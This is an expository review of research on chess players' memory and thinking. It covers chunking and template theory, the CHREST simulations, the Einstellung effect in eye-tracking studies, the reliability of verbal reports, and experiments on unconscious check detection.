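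Gobet and Simon conclude that chunks include the location and colour of the pieces, and that 50,000 is not too high. The evidence for location is good, although a mirror image also reverses the direction of every relation, and players still recalled far more than they would have from a random board. The evidence for colour is much weaker. Recall did not drop reliably when the sides changed places, so Holding could still be right that one chunk serves for both colours. Gobet and Simon's program, which stored colours separately, lost only about two points, so the test could hardly have distinguished the two possibilities. Rejecting Holding's shortcut also doesn't confirm the original estimate, which still depends on the extrapolation.

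### Piece patterns or abstract roles

The recall task measures what players remember of a position, so Chase and Simon needed a further assumption to connect it with good play. They proposed that recognising a chunk brings to mind moves that have worked with it before. Holding objected that most of Chase and Simon's chunks were pawn formations, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon replied that players can infer a good deal from the pawns about where the other pieces belong. For example, a knight belongs in front of an isolated pawn.

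A 1982 experiment by Holding and Robert Reynolds produced a more awkward result for Chase and Simon. Players saw half-random positions for a few seconds. Stronger players remembered these no better than weaker ones, but they were better at finding a good move. Gobet and Simon answer that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while calculating, so a memory test on the position shown misses much of what they know. Chase and Simon had said this from the beginning. But it means that we cannot judge how well a player will evaluate a position by counting the chunks they recall from it.

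Others doubted that chunks consist of particular pieces on particular squares. Linhares and Freitas (2010), in *Questioning Chase and Simon's (1973) "Perception in Chess"*, argue that chess is a game of abstractions, such as pressure, open files and the tightness of a defence, and that chunks must contain this kind of meaning. In their view, an expert sees the role each piece plays. They give an example of a position that they say experts regard as the same when all the pieces shift across the board together.

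Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in chess and beyond*, show that this can cause serious errors. Moving all the pieces of that position down and to the left leaves Black with no legal move, which turns a won game into a draw. Their second example is a checkmate in which White sacrifices the queen, Black's rook has to take it and shuts in its own king, and a knight gives mate. This pattern works only in a corner, because the edges of the board cut off the king's escape. Lane and Gobet concede that most shifts of the first position would leave the result unchanged, and that storing exact squares makes it harder to generalise in small, local cases, such as a pawn that can take a knight.

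These examples show that a player has to know where the edge of the board is, but not that players store exact squares. An expert who thought in roles would also notice that the shifted king could escape, because "a king with no way out" is itself a role. The mirror-image results are better evidence that players store locations, because they come from what players recalled.

Linhares and Freitas also criticize the 1973 measurements, and their case here is stronger. The relations within chunks were almost the same for the master and the beginner, with correlations above 0.9. They argue that this pattern cannot be evidence of stored chunks if a beginner, who has few or none, produces it too. Lane and Gobet reply that the master's chunks in the recall task were larger and more numerous than the beginner's, and that he took less time between glances when copying. They interpret the shared relations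 as building blocks that players of all levels use.

If that answer is right, the experiment is sound but shows less than it seemed to. The relations are evidence that people group pieces, but people can see some groups, such as three pawns in a row, without knowing chess. Chase and Simon also found similar groupings when players copied random positions, which can contain few familiar patterns. The evidence for learned chunks comes from the size of the groups and how it changes with skill, and the 1973 figures for this were small and came from one person at each level.

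Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, give better figures. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not say correctly how a knight or a pawn moves. To find chunks, they showed each position more than once and looked for pieces that a person recalled together both times, with nothing in between. This method doesn't depend on how quickly the person places the pieces. In one case it identified a single chunk of six pieces that the two-second rule split into three, because the player had hesitated over a rook and a king. With game positions, players and non-players differed on nearly every measure of their chunks, and among the rated players the size of the largest chunk increased with playing strength.

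None of this rules out abstract knowledge. Alexandre Linhares and Paulo Brum found that stronger players were better at matching positions that share an idea but not an arrangement of pieces. Merim Bilalić and Gobet objected that the players were following instructions to match positions this way. Neil Charness suggests that skilled players have several ways of representing a position and use whichever the task requires. If so, a recall task will mostly reveal piece patterns, because players have to put pieces back on squares.

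## Template theory and the recall of several boards

In Chase and Simon's theory, short-term memory holds about seven chunks, and storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds. A player who sees a position for five seconds has no time to store one and must rely on short-term memory. If another position follows straight away, its chunks should push out the earlier ones.

In 1976 Neil Charness found that a delay filled with other work hardly disturbs players' memory of a chess position. He made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, and gave some of them other tasks during the wait. This procedure badly damages people's memory for meaningless three-letter strings, but recall of the chess positions fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position did little harm.

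### Up to nine boards

In *Templates in chess memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), players from class A to grandmaster saw up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each, and then tried to rebuild them all. The percentage of pieces they recalled fell with each extra board, but the total number rose, and the strong players recalled more than the original chunking theory allows. Longer pauses between boards improved recall. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, adds that players remembered the first and last boards best, and that most people can recall at most four or five boards at about 60% accuracy.

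Recalling four boards of 25 pieces at 60% accuracy means recalling 60 pieces. The largest chunks of Chase and Simon's master typically had five pieces, so seven such chunks would hold 35 pieces.

Gobet and Simon also trained one chess master, who worked up to nine boards with an average accuracy above 70% and placed as many as 160 pieces correctly. Seven chunks would have to contain 23 pieces each to account for that, which is nearly a whole middle-game position. However, he is a special case because he had eight seconds per board and had learned a mnemonic technique that links each position to the name of a famous player. Eight seconds is long enough, by the theory's estimate, to store one such link, but he must then recall about 18 pieces from that link.

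Gobet objects to rescuing the chunking theory by supposing that masters have very large chunks and keep the largest one from each board. Large arrangements rarely recur exactly, he argues, so a master would need an enormous stock of them. Suppose 12 pieces always stand on the same squares in some type of position, while three others can each stand on any of four squares. A player who stores only exact arrangements needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chunks to cover every combination, whereas a single template covers them with a core of 12 pieces and three slots.

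### How a chunk becomes a template

Template theory keeps the sorting tree from MAPP, the 1973 program, now called a discrimination net. Each node of the net holds an image, a list of pieces on particular squares. The branches below a node are tests, and in the program that implements the theory, every test checks which piece on which square comes next. The program sorts a pattern down the net until no further test applies, then compares it with the image at that node. If the image only lacks some of the pattern's pieces, the program adds them to the image, but if the two conflict, it adds a new branch with a new node.

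A position with an isolated pawn shows how the program forms a template. White has a pawn on d4 and none on the c- or e-file, so no other pawn can defend it. If the program has met this structure in many master games, it may have a node with the white pawns on a2, b2, d4, f2, g2 and h2 and the king on g1. In these games White has a bishop on d3, c4, b3 or e2, and each placement has its own branch below the node. The program turns a node into a template when the node contains at least five pieces and more than three nodes below it share a type of piece, a square or a smaller chunk. The pawns and king become the core, and the bishop gets a slot that accepts any square. The square d5, in front of the pawn, may get a slot that accepts any piece, since Black sometimes has a knight there, sometimes a bishop and sometimes nothing.

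In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon print a template that the program learned. Its core has seven white and six black pieces, in a formation typical of the King's Indian Defence opening. It also has 13 slots, seven for squares and six for types of piece. Given one position, the program filled five of the slots with White's king, a rook and a bishop and Black's knight and a pawn, so that a single item in short-term memory stood for 18 pieces.

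A slot can also start with a default, the usual placement in that opening, which the player corrects if the board differs. According to Gobet, templates also lead to other knowledge, such as suitable moves, plans and the opening a position may come from, and some of this knowledge may be stored in slots. A player with Black who recognises the isolated pawn would thus recall both where the pieces stand and that a knight belongs on d5. A player can also reach a template without seeing the board, for instance from the opening's name.

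According to template theory, a player can remember several boards with only one template for each. The player either keeps the template's label in short-term memory or, given about eight seconds, links it to a cue in long-term memory. This would explain why longer pauses help and why most players fail beyond four or five boards.

### CHREST, from one second to sixty

The program is called CHREST, for Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures. It has a simulated eye that looks at one square at a time and takes in everything up to two squares away. The program sorts the pieces in view through the net and puts a label for any chunk it finds into a short-term memory that holds three. The largest chunk found so far always stays there and guides the eye. If a branch below that chunk tests for a piece on c4, for example, the eye moves to c4 next. When the largest chunk provides no square to look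 at, the eye moves to conspicuous pieces, to pieces that attack or defend one another, or to a part of the board it has not visited.

Every operation takes a set amount of time. Putting a chunk's label into short-term memory takes 50 milliseconds, filling a slot takes 250 milliseconds, adding pieces to a known chunk takes two seconds, and creating a new node takes eight. In a five-second exposure, the program can fill many slots but can't create a node. Gobet and Simon took most of these times from earlier work on how people learn verbal material, rather than choosing them to suit chess.

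They tested the program against 20 players, who saw positions for between one and 60 seconds. The recall of both fitted the curve

$$P = 100 - B\,e^{-c(t-1)}$$

where $P$ is the percentage of pieces correct after $t$ seconds. After one second $P$ is $100 - B$, and $c$ measures how fast the player closes the remaining gap. The program learned from master games and was stopped at three sizes, to stand for three classes of player. The fitted values for game positions were:

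| | Recall after 1 s, players | Recall after 1 s, program | $c$, players | $c$, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A (500 nodes) | 25% | 30% | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Experts (10,000 nodes) | 34% | 44% | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| Masters (300,000 nodes) | 71% | 55% | 0.435 | 0.287 |

A master remembers about as much after one second as a class A player after thirty. The program reproduces the order of recall by both skill and exposure time, and its values are close to the players' on random positions, where everyone does much worse. Agreement at five seconds is weak evidence for the program, because Gobet and Simon chose the three net sizes to match the players' recall at that exposure. The shape of the curves is a fairer test, and it shows that the largest net recalls too little. After one second the masters lead the class A players by 46 points, but the largest net leads the smallest by only 25.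 Gobet and Simon suggest that human masters may know more templates, especially from studying openings. The program also makes too few of the mistakes typical of class A players, perhaps because it has no tendency to place leftover pieces.

With the slots switched off, recall in the largest net stayed at about 64% from two seconds to ten. With slots it reached 84%, and the human masters scored between about 85% and more than 96% after ten seconds. So the program needs slots to come near a master at these exposures. This is evidence that people have slots only to the extent that no other mechanism would produce the same recall. Slots also don't explain what masters recall after one second, when the program falls furthest behind them. Without slots, the program still recalled 58% after one second, slightly more than the fitted value in the table. If the theory is right, what masters take in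 at first glance must come from large cores, and the program's cores are apparently not good enough.

### Holding's objections and SEEK

Dennis Holding called his rival theory SEEK, for search, evaluation and knowledge. In his view, masters search more and better, and judge the positions at the end of their lines more accurately. He thought their knowledge was general and largely verbal. They remember a position by its gist, as a combination of common themes or as a familiar type with some deviations, and need to learn hardly any of it by rote.

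Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, answer Holding's objections to chunking one by one. They concede that players store information in long-term memory faster than Chase and Simon had allowed, and that masters' chunks are larger; template theory includes both points. They reject his complaints about random positions, pawn formations and the estimate of 50,000 chunks, and deny that the chunking theory leaves out search. They accept that stronger players search slightly deeper on average, but they think a player with better patterns would be able to do that anyway.

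Holding's claim about verbal knowledge is the easiest to test. If players store positions largely in words, then keeping their verbal memory busy while they look at the board should ruin recall. Trevor Robbins and colleagues tried this in 1995, and a verbal task made almost no difference. A task that occupied visual and spatial memory cut recall by more than two thirds and made players about a third worse at solving chess problems. These results are strong evidence against verbal storage, but they leave open whether players remember a gist in some other form.

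SEEK also implies that improving players should search more. Charness retested one player who had risen from about 1600 to a little over 2400 in nine years. The player now chose moves faster and considered fewer candidates, and neither the size nor the depth of his search had changed much. His chunks had become larger. (As with the trained master, this is one person.)

Other results fit Holding's theory, SEEK, better. In a 1979 experiment by David Lane and Lynn Robertson, some players judged which side stood better and looked for the best move, while others counted the pieces on light and dark squares. The first group remembered the position better, unless the players knew beforehand that their memory would be tested. Gobet grants that this supports SEEK. In *Expertise Effects in Memory Recall*, Simon and Gobet (2000) think that chunking predicts it too, because people who attend to different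 things will pick up different chunks. That seems right, so the experiment doesn't favor either theory. Gobet's main complaint about SEEK is that Holding never specified it closely enough to build a program from it, though it could still be correct about what masters know.

### Long-term working memory

Some people have practised until they could repeat 80 or more digits read out at one per second. To do this, they built what Anders Ericsson calls a retrieval structure, an orderly set of places in long-term memory that they could fill almost as fast as they heard the digits. In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that strong chess players have one too, with a place for each of the 64 squares and higher levels that tie the squares together. They called the general theory long-term working memory.

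Their best evidence comes from an expert who memorised a 40-move game without seeing a board, taking about two seconds per move. Ericsson and William Oliver then named squares at random and asked him what stood on each. He answered in about two seconds and was right more than 95% of the time.

But masters recall a position much better when its pieces make sense together, which shouldn't matter much if they have a place ready for every square. Gobet reports that masters place about 5.5 pieces of a random position after five seconds, and only about 17 of 26 after a minute. Chase and Simon's master placed only about eight of the 13 pieces in an average endgame position, though 13 pieces should be easy to fit into 64 places. And if players have a single retrieval structure, as Ericsson had written, it is hard to see where they would store the second, third and fourth boards.

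Gobet considers another reading, in which players store whole patterns rather than single pieces in the higher levels of the structure. He accepts that this version fits most of the data. But he objects that pattern recognition then provides nearly all of the explanation, and that keeping recall of random positions low requires assuming rather slow storage, which goes against the point of the theory.

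Ericsson and Kintsch replied in 2000 that Gobet had criticised a general-purpose set of slots, of the kind he had proposed himself, and not their theory. They had a point about the history, since the early version of CHREST, in Gobet (1993), *A computer model of chess memory*, used a retrieval structure somewhat like theirs. He later replaced it with templates. The remaining dispute is narrower than the exchanges suggest. Both sides think that experts can store information in long-term memory quickly. In template theory, they can do so only after they have recognised the type of position, and only for the details that usually vary in it. The poor recall of random boards favours that restriction.

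### Constraint attunement

In 1998, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang objected to modelling memory before understanding what experts have to remember. Nobody plays chess to rebuild positions, so they argued that research should start with the regularities that matter to a player's goals, which they call constraints. They arrange these in five levels: the pieces on the board, their possible paths, tactics, strategies and the purpose of winning. An expert who sees that White is attacking on one wing will expect White's pieces to be massed there, and so has fewer arrangements to choose from when rebuilding the position. The more constrained the material is, the greater the expert's advantage can be, and if there are no constraints, the expert should have no advantage.

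They also proposed a test in which the pieces, as well as their squares, are chosen at random, so a board may have three black knights or lack a king. The usual random positions keep the set of pieces from a real game, which a strong player might exploit. Choosing the pieces at random removes this last constraint. Vicente and Wang predicted that skill would not affect recall of such boards, while template theory predicts a small effect, as on ordinary random boards.

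Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, ran the experiment with 36 players in four groups. The grandmasters recalled 14.8%, slightly less than the 16.3% recalled by the next strongest group, and the two weaker groups recalled 13.7% and 12.0%. After allowing for age and general visual memory, they found that recall rose by 5.2 percentage points, or a little over one piece, for every 100 points on the British rating scale, which is about the distance from an average club player to a grandmaster. CHREST had predicted 6.1 percentage points. Vicente and Wang's prediction failed, though not by much.

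This result supports chunks but provides little evidence about templates. In the program, the small advantage on such boards comes from groups of a few pieces, and Chase and Simon's original theory also predicts it. Templates matter more when only a third of the pieces are random, since the program can still occasionally find a template. It predicted that grandmasters would recall 53% of these positions, but they recalled 28%. Some players said they had concentrated on a single row or corner. When Gobet and Waters restricted the program's gaze to two rows, its results moved closer to the players'. But Gobet and Waters had not systematically recorded which players used which strategy, so attributing the gap to these strategies is a guess made after the fact.

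Vicente and Wang can reply that they never offered a mechanism. They presented constraint attunement as a description of when experts have an advantage, and as a step towards theories of how they get it. Simon and Gobet answer that this step was unnecessary, because de Groot had already described masters' units of perception as meaningful in 1946, and programs that learn from master games absorb the regularities of chess anyway. They also anticipate that Vicente and Wang might claim that even the new boards contain a constraint, such as that a square holds only one piece. The theory would be hard to refute if its defenders could always find another constraint in this way.

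### Knowledge and experience

CHREST learns templates from seeing many positions. A more recent challenge is that people also learn chess from explanations. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* describes a 2017 study by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang and illustrates it with the "bad bishop", which is stuck behind its own pawns because they stand on squares of its colour. Two positions can both have a bad bishop without sharing a visible pattern. A player who knows the concept can use it to organise either position, but CHREST can't because it doesn't represent concepts.

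Lane and Chang gave 79 players a recall task, a test on openings and strategy, and a questionnaire about how much they had played. Players who knew more remembered positions better, even after the researchers allowed for experience. This fits the view that concepts help memory beyond the help of familiar patterns. However, the players estimated their own experience, and hours of play are an imperfect measure of how many patterns someone has stored. A player who has studied openings from books will score well on the knowledge test and will also have seen many standard positions. A more convincing test would be to teach people what a bad bishop is and see whether they then recall positions with one better.

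Work with beginners has mostly looked at how patterns build up. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions over 15 sessions. Their recall and the size of their chunks grew along power curves, quickly at first and then more slowly, as the theory predicts. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes a study that tested developing players' pattern recognition by showing them 40 boards for five seconds each, half from real games and half random. A total score on such a task doesn't show whether a player has templates or only many chunks.

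### Whether a template contains a verdict

Gobet's list of what a template's slots may hold includes piece locations, possible moves, plans, and tactical and strategic features. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention evaluation, so it leaves unclear whether a master who recognises an isolated pawn also remembers who stands better. Gobet and Simon go further in their answer to Holding, citing de Groot's finding that masters arrive at suitable plans and an evaluation very rapidly. They say that a first approximation needs neither search nor any calculation of the position's merits. They think this is enough for decent speed chess, but that professional play also needs search and subtler evaluation.

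Template theory leaves open whether a player retrieves a first verdict on a position ready-made or works it out from what the template supplies. The difference matters for an isolated pawn, which gives White space and open lines while many pieces remain but tends to become a weakness once they are exchanged. A black knight on d5 may change the assessment again. A single verdict attached to the template's core would often be wrong, so a useful verdict has to depend on what is in the slots. The theory doesn't explain how the contents of the slots are combined into a judgement.

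CHREST learns patterns of pieces and sequences of moves, but not evaluations. A related program, CHUMP, links patterns to moves and plays by recognition alone, but it plays weakly. In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet suggests that players can also search from template to template, which amounts to planning which structure to aim for. Choosing between structures would require evaluating them.

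There is better evidence that players store moves with patterns. Pertti Saariluoma gave players problems with two solutions, a familiar one and a shorter but unusual one, and they tended to choose the familiar one. There are only hints that players also store evaluations. When Hans Gruber had players guess a hidden position by asking him questions, weak players asked where particular pieces stood, while experts asked about plans, the course of the game and who was better. Experts can evidently work from an evaluation towards an arrangement of pieces, which suggests that the two are connected in memory but doesn't show that they are stored together.

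The recall scores also can't show whether a master's verdict on who stands better comes with the template's core, because they count only pieces on squares. CHREST reproduces much of the pattern in those scores without evaluating the position. A better test would use pairs of positions with the same core, in which one changed piece reverses the engine's evaluation. Masters would see one position of each pair for five seconds, rebuild it, and say who stands better. If the verdict comes with the core, they should sometimes put the changed piece on the right square but still give the verdict that was correct before the change.

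## What masters can say about their own thinking

De Groot could not check whether strong players described their thinking correctly, because his only record of their thoughts was what they said. Checking this requires a second record, made at the same time, that doesn't depend on the player's words. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, got one by tracking players' eyes. Their players said they were looking for a better solution than the one they had found, but they kept looking at squares involved in the first one.

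### A familiar mate and a faster one

The experiment adapts a 1942 study by the psychologist Abraham Luchins. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), an article for general readers, describes the study. Luchins taught people a routine for measuring water with three jugs, then asked for 20 units from jugs that held 23, 49 and 3. Many people followed the routine, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, and overlooked 23 − 3. When only the short method would work, they said the problem was impossible. The first idea that came to mind kept out a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

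In the chess version, White can force checkmate in two ways. The familiar one is the smothered mate, which young players learn early: 1.Qe6+ Kh8 2.Nf7+ Kg8 3.Nh6+ Kh8 4.Qg8+ Rxg8 5.Nf7 mate. This is the queen sacrifice in the corner that Lane and Gobet used as an example. The other starts with the same check but continues 2.Qh6 and mates on the third move. A second version of the position differs only in that Black's bishop stands on h5 instead of c6. From h5 the bishop guards f7, which rules out the smothered mate, but the shorter mate still works.

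In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) first tried these boards without eye tracking. They asked 34 strong players to think aloud while looking for the shortest win, with no time limit. Anyone who missed the short mate then saw the second board. Another group of 24 weaker players saw only the second board.

| Class | Average rating | Players | Found the short mate, both mates possible | Found it, smothered mate ruled out |
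|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International master | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | not tested | 0% |

According to the protocols, every strong player, grandmasters included, noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. Those who failed to find one searched for a median of eight or nine seconds before settling on the smothered mate, about as long as the seven to ten seconds the successful players needed.

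Bilalić and his colleagues estimate that the familiar mate reduced experts to the level of players about 600 rating points weaker. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points above an opponent should score 97%. The estimate is rough because it compares three international masters out of six with five class A players out of eight, and two masters out of 11 with one class B player out of eight. For the lowest-rated groups it compares zero with zero, which would fit a larger gap just as well. The basic result, that the same people who could not see a three-move mate found it once a bishop had moved, is much firmer.

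Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that players who hadn't seen the first board solved the second in 37 seconds, whereas equally strong players who had already struggled with the first took 78 seconds.

### What the players' eyes were doing

For the eye-movement study, the researchers recruited two new groups of candidate masters and gave each group one of the boards. An infrared camera recorded which squares the players looked at and for how long. The researchers then calculated the share of time each player spent looking at squares that mattered for the smothered mate and at squares that mattered for the short mate. They did this for the first ten seconds, each quarter of the session and the last five seconds.

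Nobody in the group with both mates found the short one. They all said they had looked for a faster win after spotting the smothered mate, but throughout that time they kept looking at the squares and pieces of the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares needed for the short one. Everybody in the other group found the short mate. They divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the key squares shortly before announcing the solution.

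Bilalić and McLeod, who give the number of players in the first group as five, add that these players also solved the second board without trouble. When the researchers told them that the same quick mate had been there on the first board, they were shocked. One insisted that it must be a different problem: "I would have noticed such a simple solution." (The 2014 article gives 37 seconds as the average time before players declared the smothered mate the fastest. The earlier summary attaches the same figure to the fresh players on the second board, so one of the two may be a slip.)

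These players were wrong about what their search covered. They believed they were examining alternatives when they had hardly left the first idea, so they were far too confident that no faster mate existed. They had found the smothered mate, as they said, and there is no reason to doubt their report that they were trying to find something faster. The experiment doesn't show that they gave a false reason for a move.

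Other strong players overestimated their peers in the same way. Bilalić and his colleagues showed both mates to 12 experts, who predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. In fact, 18% of masters and none of the candidate masters found it. But the experts already knew the answer, and almost any solution looks easy once you know it.

One objection to the study is that a player can look at a square without thinking about it. Both mates begin with the same queen check and attack the same corner, so a player could be trying to improve the ending while looking at much the same part of the board. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, avoided this overlap by using problems in which the best move and the familiar move were in different regions of the board. They tested 17 experts (average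 rating 2223) and 17 unrated club players.

In one problem, a bishop check in the corner resembled a well-known mate. The check was a good move but not the best one, and eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose it. All 16 kept looking at the corner until the end, while the nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked away. In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the club players avoided it. Players seem most likely to stick with their first idea when it works well enough that they see no reason to drop it.

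The nine successful experts also returned to the corner with many short glances. Some of them later said they were planning to bring a knight into the attack there. Sheridan and Reingold therefore warn that total looking time, the measure in the original study, cannot distinguish a player who is stuck from one who is planning. That is a good reason to use several measures, but planning doesn't explain where the original players looked, since none of them found the better mate they would have been planning.

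In these interviews, players described their own thinking rather well. The nine experts said they had ruled out mate in the corner and then looked at the rest of the board, which matches the camera recording. Of the eight experts who played the bishop check, two had not ruled out mate, and the others thought the check improved White's position, which it did. However, the researchers had shown the players a picture with the corner outlined and asked about that area, so the question may have helped them remember. These players were also describing moves they had considered and rejected, whereas the candidate masters in the earlier study were describing how widely they had searched, which is harder to notice.

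### What passes through short-term memory

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out a theory of when to trust what people say about their thinking. In this model, people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. Their reports can include only what passes through short-term memory, however honest and careful they are.

Recognition is the standard example of such a step. People who recognise a friend are aware of who it is, but not of the features they recognised. Similarly, a player who recognises a smothered mate is aware of the mate, but not of the arrangement of pieces that brought it to mind. In calculation, however, the player has to hold each imagined move in mind for a moment. The theory therefore predicts that protocols will record calculation well but contain little about where candidate moves come from, which fits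 de Groot's protocols.

The theory also suggests that stronger players may have less to say before they start calculating. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players and position A, and found that masters spent 1.1 minutes on this first phase and class B players 4.2 minutes, though masters may go through the same steps faster. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an eye-movement experiment by Neil Charness and colleagues, in which players rated about 2240 looked more often at the pieces relevant to the best move than players rated about 1790 did. The difference appeared within the first five fixations, or pauses of the eye, when a player has hardly had time to form a reason for looking at those pieces.

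Ericsson and Simon distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. A player who says "knight f7, king g8, knight h6" is reporting the contents of short-term memory, while one who says "I'm looking for alternatives" is summarising a process, perhaps from what they intended to do rather than from a memory of each step. On this view, researchers measuring how widely a player has searched should count the moves in the running commentary and ignore the summary.

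Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made a stronger claim, that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People are sometimes unaware that something influenced them, or even that they responded at all. When someone asks them for a reason, they work out a plausible cause and offer that. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

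A chess master might also be guessing when explaining a move. Asked why a knight went to d5, the master may answer that a knight belongs in front of an isolated pawn. Any other master would give the same reason without knowing what the first was thinking. Nisbett and Wilson relied on comparisons of this kind. In several cases, outsiders who had only heard an experiment described gave the same explanations as the participants, and Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had been guessing too.

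*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) points out that this inference is weak. An outsider's guess and a participant's report may agree because both are right. If a master played the knight to d5 for the textbook reason, a second master would name that reason too, and their agreement would not show how the first master knew it. The paper also argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter expected. Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people supposedly can't report, and suggested studying when people do have access to them.

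Ericsson and Simon's answer is probably the most useful for chess. They think the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to, so that people had to infer an answer instead of remembering one. Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people make up plausible reasons when they have nothing to remember, but disagree about how common this is. Whether a chess player can remember the reasons for an evaluation depends on how the player reached it. A player who calculated that an endgame is lost can repeat the moves, but one who disliked the position at first sight may remember only the dislike. Any reasons that player gives may be inferences, even if they are good ones.

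### Check in 20 milliseconds

If recognition can bypass short-term memory, an expert should sometimes be able to register a fact about a position without being aware of having seen it. Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues tested this in *Playing Chess Unconsciously* (2009), using three-by-three boards. Each board had a king in the top left corner and one attacker, a rook or a knight, and players pressed one of two keys to indicate whether the king was in check. Just before each board, a different one appeared for 20 milliseconds, hidden by patterns of random dots shown before and after it.

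Answering required knowing both the piece and its square. A rook gives check from the top right corner but not from the middle of the bottom row, and the reverse is true of a knight. So if the hidden board affected the response, some process must have combined the piece and its square.

Twelve chess players responded 11 milliseconds faster, about 2% of their average response time, when the hidden board had the same answer as the visible one (both check or both not check). Twenty-four novices showed no such difference. The effect also appeared for hidden boards that were never shown openly during the experiment, so the players had not merely learned to link particular pictures with particular keys.

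Afterwards the researchers told everyone about the hidden boards and asked them to judge 128 directly. Both groups performed at chance. A test with 12 players could miss a slight ability to see the boards, but players who saw them a little better did not show a reliably larger effect.

A second experiment used no king. Twelve other players pressed one key for a rook on a light square or a knight on a dark one, and the other key for the opposite combinations. This task also requires combining piece and location, but no chess player has practised it. The hidden boards had no effect. Kiesel and her colleagues conclude that players don't combine features unconsciously in general, and that they have stored familiar checks as ready-made chunks. This is plausible, although the second task was also slower and stranger than the first, so the availability of a chunk was not the only difference between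 them.

Kiesel and her colleagues call their chess players experts, but most were of intermediate strength, with an average rating of about 1750, so the result is not about masters. It also concerns check, one of the simplest facts about a position. Check is defined by the rules, and knowing that a king is in check doesn't tell you who stands better.

Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2022), in *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, tested how far the effect extends. They compared experts, intermediates and novices on four-by-four boards with an extra pawn. When players had to detect check, experts were about 55 milliseconds faster after a first board with the same answer, and the other groups showed no reliable difference. When players had to tell checkmate from check, the effect disappeared in all groups. This suggests that players have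 to work out whether a king can escape, even on a tiny board. The first board was shown for 100 milliseconds without a pattern to hide it, and the researchers did not test whether players could see it, so the experiment is better evidence about what experts do automatically than about what they do unconsciously.

### Verbal knowledge and holistic intuition

In 1993, Nancy Cooke and colleagues published evidence that words play a larger part in what masters know than the findings above might suggest. They gave players short, high-level descriptions of chess positions, and the players recalled a position better if the description came before it than if it came afterwards. A description that comes afterwards can still help players guess where the pieces were, so the extra benefit of hearing it first must come from how players take in the board.

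The experiment shows that verbal descriptions can connect with whatever masters use to store positions, but not that masters store positions as words. The experiment by Robbins and colleagues, in which a verbal task hardly disturbed players' recall, counts against verbal storage. Template theory already allows for such a connection, since an opening's name can bring up a template. A player who can get from a description to a position can presumably often do the reverse. That is a reason to expect masters to report the type of position accurately, and perhaps its usual plans, even when they cannot explain a particular move.

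The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, took a different view. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they describe skill as developing in five stages. Beginners apply rules to separate features, such as the number of pieces on each side. Experts see the whole situation as similar to ones they have met before, without breaking it into features, and the appropriate move comes to mind along with the resemblance. On this account, masters who can't give their reasons had no separate reasons to hide or overlook. An expert pressed for an explanation has to fall back on the rules of an earlier stage.

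Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's main chess evidence is an experiment with the international master Julio Kaplan. He played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding spoken numbers at about one per second, and he more than held his own. The brothers concluded that the arithmetic occupied his analytical mind and that he was playing by intuition alone. The result is striking, but it comes from one player, and adding spoken numbers may be the wrong kind of distraction. Robbins and colleagues found that visual and spatial tasks impair chess play, so Kaplan may still have been analysing in pictures.

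The Dreyfuses may well be right about what expertise feels like, but the process underneath could still have parts. The players in Kiesel's experiment were not aware of the hidden board, yet their responses depended on whether a particular piece stood on a particular square. The evidence from mirrored boards and chunk learning also suggests that players build up positions from smaller parts. A defender of the holistic view can correctly answer that detecting a check or recalling a pawn chain is very different from judging a whole middle game, and that none of these experiments measured such a judgement. So it remains open whether a master's overall verdict combines separate evaluations or is a single response to the whole position.

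### Brain imaging of shogi and chess players

A brain scanner could in principle detect a judgement that a player does not put into words. The usual method, functional magnetic resonance imaging, tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity by several seconds. It can show that a region is more active in one task than in another, but finding out what information the region contains is much harder.

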